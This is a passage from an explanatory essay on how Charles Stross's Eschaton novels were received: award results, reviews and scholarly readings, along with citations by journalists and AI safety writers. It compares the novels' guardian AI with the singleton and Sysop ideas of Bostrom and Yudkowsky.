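There is no good evidence that the Eschaton has influenced anyone who works on AI. Both novels did well with science fiction readers. A few writers on other subjects have cited *Singularity Sky*, but for the Festival or the general idea of a singularity. AI safety researchers who mention Stross's fiction usually mean *Accelerando*.

### Hugo votes and crowded plots

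Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, who vote on the Hugo Awards, ranked *Singularity Sky* third of five novels in 2004, according to The Triplanetary Gazette's *Hugo Issue* (2004), the convention's newsletter. Lois McMaster Bujold's fantasy *Paladin of Souls* won, and Dan Simmons's *Ilium* came second. The electorate was small, with 1,093 valid final ballots across all categories, according to The Hugo Awards' *2004 Hugo Awards*. *Iron Sunrise* reached the shortlist a year later and lost to Susanna Clarke's *Jonathan Strange & Mr Norrell*, according to The Hugo Awards' *2005 Hugo Awards*. Stross did win a Hugo that year, but for "The Concrete Jungle", a novella from his series about British spies who fight occult horrors.

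Most reviewers liked Singularity Sky for its invention. Strange Horizons called it a romp "crammed full of new and fascinating ideas", and Thomas Wagner of SF Reviews described the upheaval on Rochard's World as "a tour de force of imagination", though he found the minor characters thin. The Publishers Weekly reviewer enjoyed the book despite problems with the pacing, but described the Eschaton strangely, writing that it "essentially rules the universe" when it enforces one law and ignores almost everything else.

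The most common complaint is that the books contain too much. In Black Gate, William Stoddard called the first novel "maybe just a little too rich" and compared Stross to a Stakhanovite, a Soviet worker famous for exceeding his quota. A harsher 2026 review of both novels, on the blog At Boundary's Edge, said the Festival and the revolution would have been enough for one book. The reviewer lost track of the story after Stross added the Eschaton as well. He had the same trouble with the sequel, and gave the first book three stars out of five and the second two.

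Few readers complain that the AI hardly appears. Fourmilab notes that it usually stays offstage but doesn't treat this as a fault. Monsen came closer to complaining when he noted how powerless the near-god seems in *Iron Sunrise*, but he objected mainly to the unresolved ending.

### Twice a finalist for a libertarian prize

The Libertarian Futurist Society gives the Prometheus Awards to fiction about liberty and power. Its members did not read *Singularity Sky* in time to nominate it for the best novel of 2003. Some ran a write-in campaign, which received a substantial number of votes but not enough to win. Stross won the prize in 2007 for *Glasshouse*.

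The society also has a Hall of Fame for works at least 20 years old. *Singularity Sky* was one of ten nominees for the 2025 award, and Locus' *2025 Prometheus Hall of Fame Award Finalists* (2024) lists it among the four finalists. It lost to Poul Anderson's *Orion Shall Rise*, as SFADB's *Prometheus Awards 2025* (2025) shows. Stross's novel was a finalist again the next year, as Grossberg (2025) noted in *Prometheus Hall of Fame news*, but lost to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, according to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *LFS announces 46th Prometheus awards winners* (2026).

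The Libertarian Futurist Society's summary of the novel for the 2026 contest leaves out the Eschaton, though libertarians might have a lot to say about an unelected machine that kills planets. The summary focuses on Earth's private contracts and the New Republic's secret police. Grossberg's fuller account, *Hall of Fame finalist review* (2024), describes the Eschaton and quotes its law. He approves of the clear warning on every colony and mentions that the punishments can reach many neighbouring worlds, but he doesn't ask whether a libertarian could accept such a ruler.

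Grossberg quotes a scene in which Rachel asks Vassily what he would call a parent who never let their children grow up, and tells him that this is how her people see his government. A critic of guardian AI could ask the same about a superintelligence that decides forever which machines people may use, but Grossberg applies the comparison only to the state. The society praised *Brave New World* for its warning about "seemingly benevolent world government", so its members were plainly thinking about the subject.

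Stoddard, who chairs the committee that picks the Hall of Fame finalists, was not sure the novel belonged there. He called it "kind of marginal" as libertarian fiction because none of the story takes place on Earth, so readers never see the private legal system at work.

### What scholars have written

There is little scholarship on the novels, and it concerns genre and society more than machines. Veronica Hollinger, a science fiction scholar at Trent University in Canada, treats *Singularity Sky* as an example of "New Baroque Space Opera", along with Iain M. Banks's *Consider Phlebas* and Alastair Reynolds's *Redemption Ark*. In her view, these writers are knowingly reviving one of the genre's oldest and least respected forms, and their futures reflect the complexity of the present. This fits Stross's statement that he set out to mock conventional space opera. Hollinger's reading makes the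 book a comment on its own time rather than a forecast about superintelligence. Markus Öhman's undergraduate thesis is about class and gender.

Mark Silcox's *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* sounds from its title like the missing study. Silcox starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's attack on historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Popper accepted technological predictions about what will happen if people build something in a certain way, but rejected prophecies about what will happen whatever anyone does. Silcox argues that talk of the singularity falls between the two. It resembles engineering because people would build the machines, but the singularity is also supposed to be beyond human understanding, so nobody can work out its results as an engineer would.

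Silcox then turns to fiction, but his examples are Banks's novels and Bruce Sterling's short story "The Beautiful and the Sublime", not Stross's novels. He concludes that imagining life among cleverer machines calls for even more doubt than Popper had about our ability to understand our own history. The Eschaton would have been an awkward case for Silcox, because it gets information from the future and so can prophesy events by reporting them. His paper is about a question Stross's novels raise, but it is not evidence of their influence.

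### Journalism and a rain of telephones

Two academics outside literature have explicitly used *Singularity Sky* in their work. Martin Hirst, an Australian professor of journalism, discusses it in *News 2.0* (2011), a book about whether journalism can survive the internet. The novel describes the revolutionary Burya Rubenstein as a journalist, and Hirst compares his position to that of real reporters faced with social media. Rubenstein spends years preparing for an upheaval that then makes him unnecessary. A newspaper reporter might feel just as unnecessary when readers can all publish for themselves.

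Hirst cites the novel in discussing the singularity. He concedes that some experts doubt computers will match human intelligence by the 2030s, but thinks Stross is "right enough" because technological change keeps speeding up. His argument depends only on the speed of that change, and would work equally well if the Eschaton were not in the book.

In October 2010, David Betz, who taught war studies at King's College London, suggested giving a free mobile phone to everyone in Afghanistan, in a blog post he filed under "the Department of Crazy Ideas". He hoped that open communication would loosen the Taliban's hold and strengthen the country's legitimate government. He named *Singularity Sky* as his model, and noted that contact with the more advanced culture is "utterly devastating for the status quo" of the less developed one.

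Betz certainly drew on Stross, but the novel does not support his plan very well. Betz needed phones that would harm one side in a war and help the other, but the Festival's phones ruin the rebels as well as the government. The comparison also exaggerates what a phone can do, because the phones on Rochard's World connect people to a power that grants wishes, while a real phone would mostly have let Afghans talk to each other. Betz took his idea from the Festival, and the Eschaton has no part in the plan.

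### Why AI researchers talk about *Accelerando*

Many people who work on AI safety write on the online forum LessWrong, but the clear references to Stross's fiction there are to *Accelerando* rather than the Eschaton novels. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The post criticizes people who expect a slow takeoff because they tend to picture only the early part, when humans can still follow events, and it offers the novel as a way to picture the rest.

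In the discussion that followed, one reader contrasted *Accelerando* with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In Stross's book, civilisation dismantles the inner planets to build computing hardware, and superintelligence follows from the sheer amount of it. In Vinge's, explorers accidentally revive an ancient program in an alien archive, and the program is dangerous because of how it works. The contrast resembles a real argument about whether progress in AI depends more on computing power or on better algorithms. The Eschaton computes with time loops, a third route that researchers cannot use as a model for anything they might build.

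A second, minor example of documented influence appears in the comments on *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence*, where people discuss whether very fast minds would lose interest in outer space and turn inward. One commenter says he came to a similar conclusion after reading *Accelerando*. No published work by an AI safety researcher is known to credit the Eschaton with shaping a conclusion in this way, although an old forum thread could easily contain a passing mention.

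Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Bostrom's argument about dangerous inventions, is a partial exception. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had long enjoyed Stross's novels. But he was replying to a 2011 essay in which Stross argued against the singularity, and enjoying the novels doesn't mean he borrowed ideas from them.

*Accelerando* probably gets more attention because it shows the change happening. Stross told the WELL forum that it was "the actual in-your-face novel about the singularity". It begins close to the present and follows one family through each stage, so readers can argue about where things went wrong and what somebody might have done. The Eschaton arrives complete, in a single day, before either novel starts. Most AI safety research studies how to train, test and monitor a system while people still control it, and Stross's backstory skips that period.

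Readers also like to call Stross's superintelligences "weakly godlike". The origin of the phrase is unclear, and it may not have started with the Eschaton. In *Singularity Sky*, Martin uses a similar expression, "weakly superhuman", for some of the helpful machines the Festival hands out. That expression probably comes from Vinge, whose 1993 essay on the singularity distinguished weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. "Weakly godlike" looks like a joke built on the same pattern. If so, it is evidence of Vinge's influence on Stross and his readers.

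### Resemblances and shared sources

Neither Bostrom nor Tegmark cites the novels, although both later described something much like the Eschaton. Bostrom published his definition of a singleton a year after *Iron Sunrise*, and Tegmark described his Gatekeeper 12 years after that. They could easily have thought of a guardian that stops its rivals without reading Stross, because anyone who worries about a dangerous technology and doubts that governments can control it is likely to imagine a more powerful police force.

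The dates also make borrowing less likely in the case of Yudkowsky's Sysop. Stross had finished a first draft of *Singularity Sky* by 1998, although he rewrote it heavily afterwards. Yudkowsky described the Sysop in 2001, two years before the novel was published, and nobody has suggested that Stross took the Eschaton from him.

Stross had reading and acquaintances in common with Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson. In the 1990s all three took part in a mailing list run by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits. In the discussion Lebkowsky introduced, Stross said he had first met the novelist Ken MacLeod through the list, and he called himself a "fellow-traveller" who shared the group's goals but doubted some of its methods. The writer R. U. Sirius told him in the same discussion how much he had enjoyed the novel's parody of the Extropians.

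As far as we can document, people already thinking about superintelligence influenced Stross more than his novels influenced them. He took the idea of the singularity from Vinge, knew the Extropians well enough to make fun of them, and put both into a space opera. If the Eschaton resembles the guardians that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, shared sources explain the resemblance at least as well as borrowing does.

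Stross has done little to promote the books as serious thought about AI. In *Response, Part 2* (2009), written for the academic blog Crooked Timber, he called himself a "wildly vacillating agnostic" on the singularity. He thought it a neat idea to experiment with, and neither believed nor disbelieved that it would happen. He had originally called *Singularity Sky* *Festival of Fools*, but Richard Paul Russo's *Ship of Fools* came out around the same time, and Stross's editor suggested using "singularity", then a buzzword. Stross complained that he had been stuck with the word ever since.

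By 2017 Stross had become more firmly skeptical of the singularity. In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Germany, he warned the audience not to assume that he expected a singularity because he had written *Singularity Sky* and *Accelerando*, and he briefly ruled one out. He then gave the business corporation as an existing example of artificial intelligence with its own goals, describing it as very old and very slow.
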